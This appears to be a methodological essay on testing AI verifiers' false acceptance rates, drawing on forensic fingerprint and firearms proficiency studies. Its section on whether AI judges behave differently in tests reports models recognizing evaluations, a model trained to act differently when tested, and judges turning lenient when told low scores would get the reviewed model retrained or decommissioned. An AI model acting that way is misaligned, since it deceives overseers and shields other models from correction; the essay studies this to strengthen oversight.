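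### Establish independently which outputs are wrong

Fingerprint researchers can know who left a print by watching the person leave it. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of practice cases built this way from the prints of about 100 donors. Examiners had previously shared difficult cases from their own casework, but nobody knew for certain who had left those prints.

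An answer key based on majority opinion can count errors as correct, though it is easier to produce when the truth is hard to establish. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells tests to forensic laboratories, partly relies on majority opinion. In a 2023 test, it asked examiners whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. According to Scurich and Albright, the company accepted "no" as correct but also accepted "inconclusive" because it was the most common answer. Having a panel of AI judges vote on an answer key would create a worse problem. If most of the judges missed an error, the key would mark the flawed work as correct, and the verifier would get credit for accepting it.

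There are three practical ways to obtain wrong outputs whose status the tester knows.

| Source of wrong outputs | How the tester knows they are wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The tester inserted the error into correct work | The error may be unlike those the generator makes |
| Natural errors in ordinary work | Experts examined the work | Experts are slow and may miss the subtlest errors |
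| Natural errors on tasks with checkable answers | The tester has an answer or a thorough set of software tests that the verifier cannot see | The tasks may be unlike the live work |

Planted errors allow a clean comparison, since a judge can review the same output with and without the mistake. They are also the best way to test for a known danger, such as a report that fails to mention a missing file. But someone has to think of each mistake first, and those that come to mind easily may also be easy to catch. AceMath-7B-RM's low false acceptance rate was measured on planted errors.

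A less obvious problem with natural errors is that experts can miss them. The tester then labels the flawed output "correct", and if the verifier accepts it, the test records a true acceptance instead of a false one. The measured false acceptance rate will therefore tend to be too low. Expert review is also least reliable for convincing errors, which are the ones this test most needs to include.

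Tasks with checkable answers avoid much of this, because the generator makes its own mistakes and the tester can easily identify wrong final answers. A correct final answer can still rest on faulty reasoning, so if the verifier is supposed to judge reasoning too, experts should read a sample of the outputs with correct answers. People also tend to use AI judges on work that has no answer key, such as reports and research proofs, and a verifier that does well on competition mathematics may do badly there. A sensible test would get most of its wrong outputs from checkable tasks that resemble the live work, add a smaller set reviewed by experts, and use planted errors to test for particular dangers. It should report a separate false acceptance rate for each source.

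### Take the wrong outputs from the generator in use

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that a verifier must be tested on errors from the generator it will oversee, rather than on synthetic errors or another model's. In Han's model, the chance of a false acceptance varies from one error to the next, so a verifier could catch nearly all random errors and still miss the kinds its generator tends to make.

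Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary errors and 90% of proofs that omit a necessary condition. If 2% of the planted errors in a test are omitted conditions, the measured false acceptance rate will be about 7%:

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.7%

If omitted conditions make up 40% of the generator's own errors, the rate in use will be 39%:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 90% = 39%

The verifier behaves identically in both calculations. Only the mix of errors has changed.

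Han's paper is theoretical, and its experiments use simulated data. For real evidence it cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from outside. This supports a slightly different point, because the errors were the same and only the way the models encountered them changed. If a model will check its own work within the same conversation in live use, the test has to be set up that way too. Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports Han's advice more directly, because one judge accepted far more of a stronger generator's wrong solutions than of a weaker one's.

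A tester can collect errors by running the generator on tasks as hard as the live ones, with the same prompt and tools, and keeping every wrong output. Keeping only the interesting ones would make the sample unrepresentative. If the live generator revises its work before submitting it, the tester should collect the revised version, since revision may remove obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones.

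Forensic laboratories have also had trouble with artificial test material. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mixes fake cases into its analysts' work, at first made the drug samples for these cases from standards bought from a vendor. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts easily spotted these samples because they did not look like the drugs sold in Houston. The center switched to real drug evidence that the police were about to destroy.

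### Include close non-matches

Fingerprint examiners can usually exclude a random wrong print easily. A close non-match is more dangerous. It comes from a different person but resembles the crime-scene print more than a random print would. Database searches tend to produce close non-matches because they are designed to find the most similar prints on file. The AI equivalent is a wrong output that closely resembles a correct one, such as Aletheia's flawed proof of problem 7.

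Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, put two such pairs into a mandatory test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. In each pair, examiners saw eight points that agreed, followed by one that did not. False identifications made up 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) on the first pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the second. In their written comments, many of the examiners who made false identifications recorded no important difference between the prints. A smaller number noticed differences but often dismissed them as unimportant artifacts. Similarly, the AI reviewers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment raised concerns about fabricated papers but still gave them passing scores.

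These rates are more than 70 times those in the two FBI studies, but the results do not necessarily conflict. If one in every 100 non-matching pairs were as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's, and examiners never erred on the other 99, they would still make false identifications on about 0.2% of all non-matching pairs.

The 16% and 28% error rates may also not be typical of difficult prints. Koehler and Liu used only two pairs, and their instructions discouraged inconclusive answers, in keeping with Chinese practice. Eldridge and colleagues report that when earlier studies used one of these pairs, 11 of 124 examiners made a false identification in one study and 3 of 29 in another. Error rates were far lower in the FBI studies, which also chose difficult non-matching pairs. Eldridge and colleagues cite another study in which 158 experts judged five close non-matches, with a false positive rate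 of 2.2%. The error rate on close non-matches therefore seems to vary a great deal from pair to pair, so a test needs many close non-matches. It should report their error rate separately, because an average over all wrong outputs would hide it.

Test items described as "challenging" may still be easy. Ames II is a large study of whether firearms examiners can tell if two bullets or two cartridge cases came from the same gun. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports its results for 173 volunteers, with false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. But according to *A call for open science in forensics* (Albright and Scurich, 2024), many of the non-matching items came from guns with different class characteristics. These are features shared by all guns of the same design, such as caliber, and an examiner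 who sees that they differ can very easily exclude a match. The investigators originally said that the study contained no such comparisons, but later acknowledged that it might. For three years after the study, outsiders asked for the complete data and did not get it. Anyone publishing a verifier's error rate should therefore publish the test items, or at least the result for each one.

The 2023 bullet test shows how much easy items can lower an error rate. One of its four bullets came from a different type of gun, and only one examiner in 279 wrongly matched it. On the other three bullets, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. The average rate for all four was 14.5%. If the test had contained three easy bullets for every hard one, the same examiners' error rate would have been about 5%.

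Even specialists have difficulty finding good close non-matches, which are similar-looking prints from different sources. Eldridge and colleagues asked ten experts which areas of skin were most likely to produce them, then compared examiners' results on prints from those areas with their results on prints left in ordinary handling. Examiners made few false identifications in either group, but they made more on the ordinary prints. The image pairs may not have included the closest matches available, so the experts' criteria might still have some value. Even so, it is risky to assume that a person can tell by looking which errors will fool a verifier.

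A tester can search AI outputs for close non-matches, much as a fingerprint database does. The generator could attempt each checkable task dozens of times, and the tester could keep wrong answers that recur or that a different verifier accepts. The tester should not estimate the false acceptance rate of the verifier under test from outputs that verifier has already accepted, because choosing them on that basis guarantees a bad result. The tester should also remove giveaways, such as error messages or text that breaks off mid-sentence, from a separate set of outputs. Eldridge and colleagues cropped their images for a similar reason, and cropped the matching pairs in the same way so that the cropping would not reveal which pairs matched.

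### Hide the proportion of wrong items

People who think they know what a test contains may answer accordingly. Some examiners in the 2023 bullet test assumed that at least one bullet had to match, according to a professional association's inquiry cited by Scurich and Albright. In another test with a high error rate, an examiner with more than 30 years of experience assumed that every bullet matched one of the known samples. In the 2025 fingerprint study, by contrast, the researchers did not tell participants how many pairs matched or let them skip or reorder pairs (To and Cuellar 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

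An AI judge that reviews each output in a new session cannot count how many it has rejected. It can still get a hint of the proportion of wrong outputs from its instructions, for example if the test prompt says "some of these solutions contain errors" and the live prompt does not. A judge that reviews outputs in batches, or remembers earlier ones, could also notice the pattern of errors, as a person would. The tester should use the live prompt, put the items in random order and give no hint of how many are wrong.

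The hidden proportion of wrong outputs can be much higher than in live work, because the false acceptance rate covers only wrong outputs. In the 2011 study, each examiner saw an average of 33 non-matching pairs. The 2025 study gave each examiner 80, and so far more opportunities to make a false identification. A test still needs plenty of correct outputs, because without them a verifier that rejected everything would seem perfect.

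Where possible, each task should appear once with a correct output and once with a wrong one, in separate sessions. Eldridge and colleagues did this with fingerprints, pairing every crime-scene mark with a matching print for one group of examiners and a non-matching print for another. If a judge rejects both outputs, the cause may be the task or the format rather than the error.

### Slip test items into live work

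A proficiency test checks whether someone can do a job. It is declared if the person knows about the test, and blind if the test looks like an ordinary case. One reason declared tests may make people look more capable than they are is that people may take more care when they know someone will mark the result. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories received both kinds of sample and reported false positives and false negatives more often on the blind ones. That is the most direct comparison available here, but it is almost 50 years old.

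The other reason is that the tests are often easy. Error rates on Collaborative Testing Services' firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright report that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. People taking the 2023 test also knew they were being tested, but the false match rate on its harder bullets was still 19.2%, so difficult items can expose errors even in a declared test.

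Ulery and colleagues thought participants ideally should not know they are being tested, but doubted many laboratories could manage this with physical evidence. The Houston center has done so since 2015. Its quality staff, who work separately from the laboratory sections, invent names, dates of birth and offenses, and send fake evidence through the police property room. By 2018, the center aimed for fake cases to equal about 5% of the cases each section completed in a month. Analysts had completed 901 fake cases by the end of that year, all satisfactorily, and had identified 51 as fake.

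Analysts cited small clues when they suspected a case was fake. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood samples arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would naturally hold it, and one item's custody record showed that the quality staff had handled it. The center gave analysts a gift card for catching a fake case and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. It used their explanations to make later cases more convincing.

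CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary by a US forensic statistics center, reports that examiners searched for the sources of 376 prints in 144 fake cases. They made no false identifications, but they concluded that 41% of the prints had no match, although the right person was in the database. Most of those failures seem to have come from the search software, since examiners missed only two matches when the software returned the right candidate. A test that gave examiners ready-made pairs could not have found this weakness.

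*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners in the firearms section made no false matches in 51 fake cases. The cases included 143 comparisons of items from different guns, but the examiners called 106 of these inconclusive, which the center treats as satisfactory. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, so the result describes the laboratory's procedure rather than one person's accuracy. Counting inconclusive answers differently can change an error rate considerably, but the blind results at least show how often examiners give them when they believe a case is real.

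Neither result shows that Houston's examiners would avoid false identifications on close non-matches. The fingerprint searches used only a local database, which probably returned fewer deceptively similar prints than the FBI's would have. A blind test with easy items can be as misleading as a declared one, so the seeded items should include close non-matches from the earlier stages of the test.

Seeding is easier with an AI verifier because its work is already electronic. A developer can add outputs with known answers to the queue that the verifier reads. If the verifier receives 2,000 outputs a day, a 5% target would mean 100 seeded ones, some correct and some wrong. The seeded outputs should have the same kinds of file names, timestamps and formatting as the rest. An agentic judge may also inspect the files, logs and version history around a seeded output, so these need to be consistent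 with it. For example, a software project in which every file was created in the same second could reveal that it was seeded.

The developer also needs to remove seeded outputs after the verdict. Otherwise, an incorrect output that the verifier accepts could reach a user, or training could reward the generator for it. Houston's staff faced a similar risk, so they kept fake fingerprints out of the state and federal databases and fake cartridge cases out of the national ballistics network. The developer should store the list of seeded items where neither the generator nor the verifier can read it.

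### Whether AI judges behave differently in tests

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes research that found AI models can often recognize a test, and that larger models are better at it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Because they created the difference deliberately, their experiment shows only that a model can behave differently in tests.

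Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other. Even so, one outside evaluator was concerned enough to decline to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

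This research is mostly about how models themselves behave, and a model checking someone else's work may have less reason to change its behavior. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, studied judges directly. They had three AI judges assess 1,520 responses and changed only a sentence in the instructions about the consequences of the verdicts. When told that low scores would lead to the model under review being retrained or decommissioned, the judges became more lenient. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Reading the judges' written reasoning was not enough to detect the effect.

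The result from Gupta and colleagues gives good reason to worry about telling a judge that it is being tested, although they did not test whether judges recognize a test. A test prompt that says "this is an evaluation" may imply that nothing depends on the verdict, while a live prompt may describe real consequences. Either statement could change how readily the judge accepts work, so the safest course is to use exactly the same instructions in both.

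A developer can also measure how labeling test items changes a verifier's false acceptance rate. The developer could randomly split a set of wrong outputs in half, send one half to the verifier labeled as test items, and send the other half through the live queue unlabeled. A lower false acceptance rate on the labeled half would mean that declared tests understate how often this verifier accepts wrong work. The comparison would not show whether the verifier had also recognized some of the unlabeled items as tests.

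To check whether seeded outputs blend in with live ones, a developer can show a separate copy of the judge a mixture of both and ask which are seeded. If the copy does no better than chance, the seeded outputs probably blend in. If it does better, its explanations can help the developer fix them, much as the analysts' explanations did in Houston. Asking the judge whether it is in a test is less useful, because the question suggests that it is. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added an instruction asking models to say whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so in 7 of 10 runs, but the transcripts showed that models had treated the instruction as evidence of an evaluation.

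### Repeat the test when the generator changes

A new generator can change a verifier's error rates even if the verifier stays the same. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows how this can mislead a developer who uses an AI judge to compare a new version of a system with the old one. Suppose the share of correct outputs rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge's rate of accepting correct outputs is three percentage points lower for the new version. The judge's results will then show a fall of 0.25 points, even though the share of correct outputs rose by 2 points.

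The example's figures fit a judge with a discernment (true acceptance rate minus false acceptance rate) of 0.85 on the old version. The judge would have registered 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points of the real 2-point improvement. But it also rejects an extra 3% of the new version's correct outputs. These make up 65% of all its outputs, so the measured score loses 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points.

A rise in false acceptances can instead make a worse generator look better. Suppose the share of correct outputs falls from 65% to 64%, and the same judge accepts three percentage points more of the new version's wrong outputs. The drop in correct outputs lowers the acceptance rate by 0.85 points, but the extra false acceptances raise it by 1.08 points (3% of the 36% of outputs that are wrong). The new version appears about 0.2 points better.

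A developer can't detect either error by comparing the two acceptance rates. Before using the verifier to compare versions, they need to test it on a fresh set of wrong and correct outputs from the new generator, with known answers. They also need to repeat the test after changing the verifier's model, rules or prompt, or after changing the generator's prompt or tools in ways that could alter its mistakes. Between these larger tests, the seeded items can give an early warning, but only if the developer replaces them as the generator changes. Otherwise they will keep measuring how well the verifier catches the old generator's errors.

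## Calculating the false acceptance rate and its upper limit

Calculating a false acceptance rate takes a single division, but people disagree about which cases belong in the denominator. A test that finds few errors also leaves a lot of doubt about the true rate. The fingerprint studies have led to arguments about both issues.

### Decide what goes in the denominator

Ulery and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.1% in their 2011 study, while PCAST reported 0.17% from the same six false identifications. The full counts, reproduced in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019), show why the rates differ. Examiners gave 5,543 responses to non-matching pairs. They judged the crime-scene print useless in 558 of these, and good enough to exclude someone but not to identify anyone in another 902. The other 4,083 responses were 6 false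 identifications, 3,622 correct exclusions and 455 inconclusive verdicts.

Ulery and colleagues divided 6 by 4,083 and got 0.147%, which rounds to 0.1%. PCAST left out the inconclusive verdicts and divided 6 by 3,628, which gives 0.165%. Most of the gap between 0.1% and 0.165% comes from rounding.

People also quote two rates for the 2025 study, 0.2% and 0.29%. *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, reports 23 false identifications. To and Cuellar count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, and 23 divided by 11,394 is 0.20%. Hicklin and colleagues report that examiners found the print unusable in 17.2% of those responses and were inconclusive in 12.9%. Excluding these leaves about 7,970 definite answers and a rate of 0.29%.

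| Responses to non-matching pairs | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 6/5,543 = 0.11% | 23/11,394 = 0.20% |
| Leaving out unusable prints | 6/4,985 = 0.12% | about 23/9,430 = 0.24% |
| Leaving out inconclusive verdicts too | 6/3,953 = 0.15% | about 23/7,970 = 0.29% |

The 0.15% is slightly lower than PCAST's figure because it includes 325 correct exclusions based on the poorer prints. The error rate roughly doubled when both rates are calculated on the same basis, whichever basis is used. Comparing the published 0.1% with 0.29% would make it seem to have nearly tripled. One participant made 13 of the 23 errors.

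An AI verifier's measured false acceptance rate depends on whether the tester counts wrong outputs that would never reach the verifier in live use. Suppose a coding system discards programs that don't compile before its AI judge sees them. If 400 of 1,000 wrong programs in a test don't compile, and the judge accepts 30 of the other 600, its false acceptance rate is 5%. Including the 400 would lower the rate to 3% without making the judge any better.

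### Treat inconclusive verdicts according to what happens next

Inconclusive verdicts are common. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found low error rates among 228 firearms examiners, but more than a fifth of all their decisions were inconclusive.

Most forensic researchers count inconclusive verdicts as correct, according to Khan and Carriquiry (2022) in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*. Collaborative Testing Services, which sells tests to laboratories, counted them as errors until about 1998 and seems to have changed its policy partly because error rates in firearms work were high. PCAST preferred to leave them out of the calculation, because fingerprint evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite conclusion. Other researchers would count an inconclusive verdict as an error if the evidence was good enough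 for a definite answer, as judged by a panel of experts or the majority of participants.

In *'Inconclusives'*, Biedermann (2026) objects to this last proposal. An examiner who says "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source of a print, so there is nothing to compare with the truth. Calling the verdict an error requires a separate judgment about what the examiner should have said.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that a method that always answers "inconclusive" makes no false identifications or false exclusions, just like a perfect method. They also give a less extreme example that compares two imaginary methods. The last three rows below show the false positive rate under each way of treating inconclusive verdicts.

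| | Method 3 | Method 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs: identified / inconclusive / excluded | 89% / 10% / 1% | 59% / 40% / 1% |
| Non-matching pairs: identified / inconclusive / excluded | 1% / 40% / 59% | 1% / 10% / 89% |
| False positive rate, inconclusive counted as correct | 1% | 1% |
| False positive rate, inconclusive left out | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| False positive rate, inconclusive counted as an error | 41% | 11% |

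Readers cannot tell from any of the three rates whether an inconclusive verdict makes a pair of prints more or less likely to match. Inconclusive verdicts are four times as common for non-matching pairs as for matching ones with Method 3, and the reverse is true with Method 4. Swofford and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole table, with two rows for the truth and three columns for the verdicts, because readers can calculate any of the rates from it but cannot reconstruct the table from a rate.

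They also separate whether a verdict was correct from whether the examiner followed the method. An inconclusive verdict can't be correct or incorrect, but it can be inappropriate if the method's rules called for a definite answer. A tester can do the same check on an AI judge whose prompt allows "unsure" only when a file is missing, by looking at whether the file was there.

AI verifiers fail to give a clear verdict for more reasons than examiners do. A verifier may answer "unsure", run out of time, or return text that the surrounding software cannot read as a verdict. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting how often a verifier returns an invalid response. The tester also needs to know how the live system handles these cases, since that determines whether the wrong output gets through.

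Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 wrong outputs. It accepts 20, rejects 780, answers "unsure" on 120, times out on 50 and returns an unreadable verdict on 30.

| What the live system does without a clear verdict | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Holds every such output back | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Holds back "unsure" outputs but passes the rest | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Passes everything the judge does not reject | 220/1,000 = 22% |

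Leaving out the 200 unclear cases would give 2.5%, which is the false acceptance rate for the judge's definite verdicts but not for any of these three systems. If the live system retries after a timeout, the test should retry the same number of times and record the final result. If it sends unclear cases to a person, the tester should report how many, because reviewing them takes that person's time and the person may also accept wrong work.

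### Find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible

A verifier that rejects all 300 wrong outputs in a test may still have a false acceptance rate above zero. If its true rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of rejecting all 300. At any higher rate, that chance would be even smaller. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, the highest rate at which the verifier would still have at least a 5% chance of making no false acceptances in the test.

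For a clean test of n wrong outputs, the bound p is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show a rate below 0.1%, a verifier would have to reject about 3,000 wrong outputs without a mistake. PCAST's report describes experts who made no false identifications in 444 comparisons of randomly chosen non-matching prints, which shows only that their error rate on such prints was probably below 1 in 148.

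Each false acceptance raises the number of outputs needed:

| False acceptances in the test | Upper bound | Wrong outputs needed to show less than 1% | Wrong outputs needed to show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |
| 6 | 11.8/n | 1,180 | 11,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700 | 17,000 |

These numbers are approximate and are most accurate for low rates. The row for six errors reproduces PCAST's bound for the 2011 fingerprint study, since 11.8 divided by 3,628 is 0.33%, or 1 in 306.

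A test just large enough to show a rate below 1% when it finds no false acceptances will usually fail a good verifier. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding none in 300 outputs is only 22%. Even with 1,180 outputs, where the verifier can pass with up to six false acceptances, its chance of passing is about 62%. The tester should choose the number of outputs in advance and make it large enough to allow for a few errors. If the tester instead keeps adding outputs until the bound looks good enough, the bound loses its 95% guarantee.

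The 95% is how often the procedure would give a bound above the true rate over many tests, not the probability that this verifier's rate is below the bound. Hendricks and Neumann criticize PCAST's phrase "could be as high as" because it doesn't indicate how probable such a high rate is. They prefer Bayesian methods, which do give a probability but need a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. For a test of independent outputs with no false acceptances, starting with all rates equally plausible gives almost the same limit as the rule of three, so in simple cases the choice of method affects how the limit should be worded more than the limit itself.

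### Report the estimate as well as the bound

PCAST emphasized upper bounds because it was mainly worried about underestimating the false positive rate. It wanted jurors to hear that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to the 2011 study and 1 in 18 according to a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police.

In the Miami-Dade study, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers on non-matching pairs. The error rate was 4.2% (1 in 24), with an upper bound of 5.4% (1 in 18). The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors but could not be certain. Without those 35, the estimate falls to 1 in 137 and the bound to 1 in 73. PCAST printed both versions but kept the higher one for jurors because it thought removing errors after seeing the results was wrong.

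Brandon Garrett, a law professor, then told newspaper readers that a study had shown a "1 in 18 error rate" for fingerprint comparison. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist, called this ridiculous. *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016), a post on a forensic science and law blog, agreed, arguing that Garrett had picked the most extreme figure from the weaker of the two studies and that an upper bound is not an estimate. It also acknowledged that PCAST's bounds account only for chance variation in the sample, and that generalizing from an experiment to real cases adds more uncertainty than that.

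The objection to Garrett's wording is correct. The Miami-Dade estimate was 1 in 24, and 1 in 18 was the plausible upper limit after allowing for chance. But PCAST had good reason to count the apparent clerical errors, because nobody could establish which errors were clerical, and a clerical error that reaches court can lead to a wrongful conviction as easily as a misjudgment can. The fairest summary gives the estimate, the upper limit and the number of disputed errors.

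AI tests produce clerical errors too. A script may look for the word "correct" and count "not correct" as an acceptance. If the live system uses the same script, the wrong output would get through there as well, so the false acceptance counts. If the fault exists only in the test software, the tester should fix it and process every verdict again. Correcting only the errors that counted against the verifier would leave any that had favored it.

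### Allow for outputs that share a cause

The rule of three assumes that verdicts are independent, so knowing the verdict on one output doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Test outputs often break this assumption. If a generator makes eight attempts at the same problem, several may contain the same mistake, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it again.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation. It is 0 when outputs from the same group are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 when all outputs in a group always get the same result. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation reduces the effective size of the test:

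design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

*Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 among the failures of a rule-based answer checker on groups of eight attempts at the same problem. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so 3,000 outputs carry about as much information as 640 independent ones. Finding no false acceptances would show a rate below about 0.5%, not 0.1%. To reach 0.1%, the tester would need about 14,000 outputs in groups of eight, or 3,000 outputs, each from a different problem.

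Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the correlation among an AI judge's false acceptances could be higher or lower than 0.53. According to the review, some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is. The cause matters for explaining the failures, but correlation from shared difficulty still reduces the information in the test.

When the correlation is unknown, a tester can count problems instead of outputs. The 3,000 outputs come from 375 problems. If the judge accepted none of the outputs, the share of problems with any false acceptance is probably below 3/375, or 0.8%. If each problem has the same number of outputs, the false acceptance rate per output can't be higher than that share, however strong the correlation is. Running the judge five times on each output doesn't lower this limit, because it measures how consistent the judge is on the same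 375 problems.

In the forensic studies, errors also cluster by examiner. David Kaye, a legal scholar, discusses a firearms study in which a few examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives in 1,443 comparisons. Monson and colleagues found that about 80% of their examiners made no false positives or false negatives on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases.

Hendricks and Neumann reanalyzed the 2011 fingerprint study to account for examiners and prints being used in more than one comparison. They simulated the experiment many times with different error rates and kept the rates that produced results like the real ones. Their estimates broadly agreed with those of Ulery and colleagues, but the range of plausible values was much wider. PCAST assumed that the comparisons were independent when it calculated its upper limit of 1 in 306, so that limit is probably too low.

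### Account for missing verdicts

Participants in the 2025 fingerprint study should have given 156 × 80 = 12,480 responses to non-matching pairs, but they gave 11,394, including 23 false identifications. If 2% of the almost 1,100 missing responses had also been false identifications, the total would have nearly doubled.

Whether this matters depends on why the responses are missing. If people drop cases at random, the estimate loses some precision but stays right on average. But Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also left a disproportionate share of comparisons unanswered. Their simulations suggest that ignoring this pattern can make error rates look far too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023) develops statistical models to adjust for missing responses, but they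 rely on assumptions about the missing answers.

Some test cases end without a verdict because a provider's server fails, a file is too long for the judge, or the judge refuses to discuss the content. Long outputs are more likely to cause some of these failures, and they have more room for undetected errors. If the tester drops the failed cases, the measured rate reflects shorter and probably easier work. A better approach is to rerun failures that only the test software caused and treat the rest as the live system would.

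If some verdicts are still missing, the tester can find the range of possible rates without making assumptions about them by calculating the rate twice, counting them all first as rejections and then as acceptances. With 5 false acceptances in 980 verdicts and 20 missing, the number of false acceptances among the 1,000 outputs lies between 5 and 25, so the observed rate lies between 0.5% and 2.5%.

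### Check the labels before trusting a low rate

Errors in the answer key can easily outnumber a good verifier's false acceptances. *Checking the Checkers* reports mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematical solutions. In another study it covers, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers collected from a model were correct.

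Correct outputs in the "wrong" pile make the false acceptance rate look too high. If c is the share of outputs labeled wrong that are really correct, then:

measured rate = (1 − c) × false acceptance rate + c × true acceptance rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones. If 2% of the outputs labeled wrong are actually correct, the measured false acceptance rate will be 2.9%. If 16.4% are actually correct, the measured rate will be 16.4%, and almost all of the apparent false acceptances will be correct outputs that the verifier was right to accept.

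Mistakes in the other direction, where experts label wrong outputs as correct, make a verifier look better. Suppose a verifier accepts 50 of 1,000 wrong outputs, a rate of 5%. If the experts label 20 of the wrong outputs as correct, and the verifier accepts 18 of those 20, the test will record 32 false acceptances in 980 outputs, or 3.3%. A larger test will not correct either bias, but will only bring the upper bound closer to the biased rate.

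When there are only a few apparent false acceptances, experts can reread all of them. But rechecking only those cases can lower the measured rate and never raise it, which is close to the selective removal that PCAST warned against. The experts should also recheck a random sample of the other outputs, including accepted ones labeled correct, without knowing the verdict on any of them. The tester should decide before the test how many to recheck and what will happen when a label changes.

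### Use AI verdicts to stretch human labels

Human labels are expensive, so it is natural to combine a few of them with a large number of AI verdicts. One way is to work backwards from the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. That share depends on the base rate and the two acceptance rates, so someone who knows the other three quantities can work out the base rate:

base rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

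If a judge accepts 80% of all outputs, 95% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones, the base rate of correct outputs is (80 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 77%. The 30% has to come from human labels, so collecting more AI verdicts does not make it more precise. If people have labeled only 50 wrong outputs, the true figure could easily be 24% or 36%, making the base rate 79% or 75%.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculated when this method needs fewer human labels than having people check a random sample. Eight models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and generator on each of two benchmarks. The method saved labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

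The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number of labels by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. This is because the calculation divides by discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, so a small gap magnifies every uncertainty. Even the results for the six successful pairs are optimistic, since Choi and colleagues left out the work of finding enough wrong outputs for people to label.

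A related approach, prediction-powered inference, combines an AI judge's verdicts on all outputs with human labels on a random sample. If the judge accepts 80% of all outputs, but in the sample it accepts six percentage points more than people do, the corrected estimate of the share people would accept is 74%. The correction comes from the same outputs as the estimate, so it doesn't depend on error rates from an older test. But the correction is uncertain when there are few labels.

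AI judgments can also help decide which outputs people should read. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled at random from each group. With 200 labels spread in proportion to group size, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so grouping gives the same precision with roughly a fifth fewer labels. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many of the labels went to small groups.

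The same idea works for finding false acceptances in live use. Suppose a verifier has accepted 10,000 outputs and rejected 2,000, and a second model flags 500 of the accepted ones as doubtful. People read a random sample from each group.

| Group | Outputs | Sample | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted, not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 95 |
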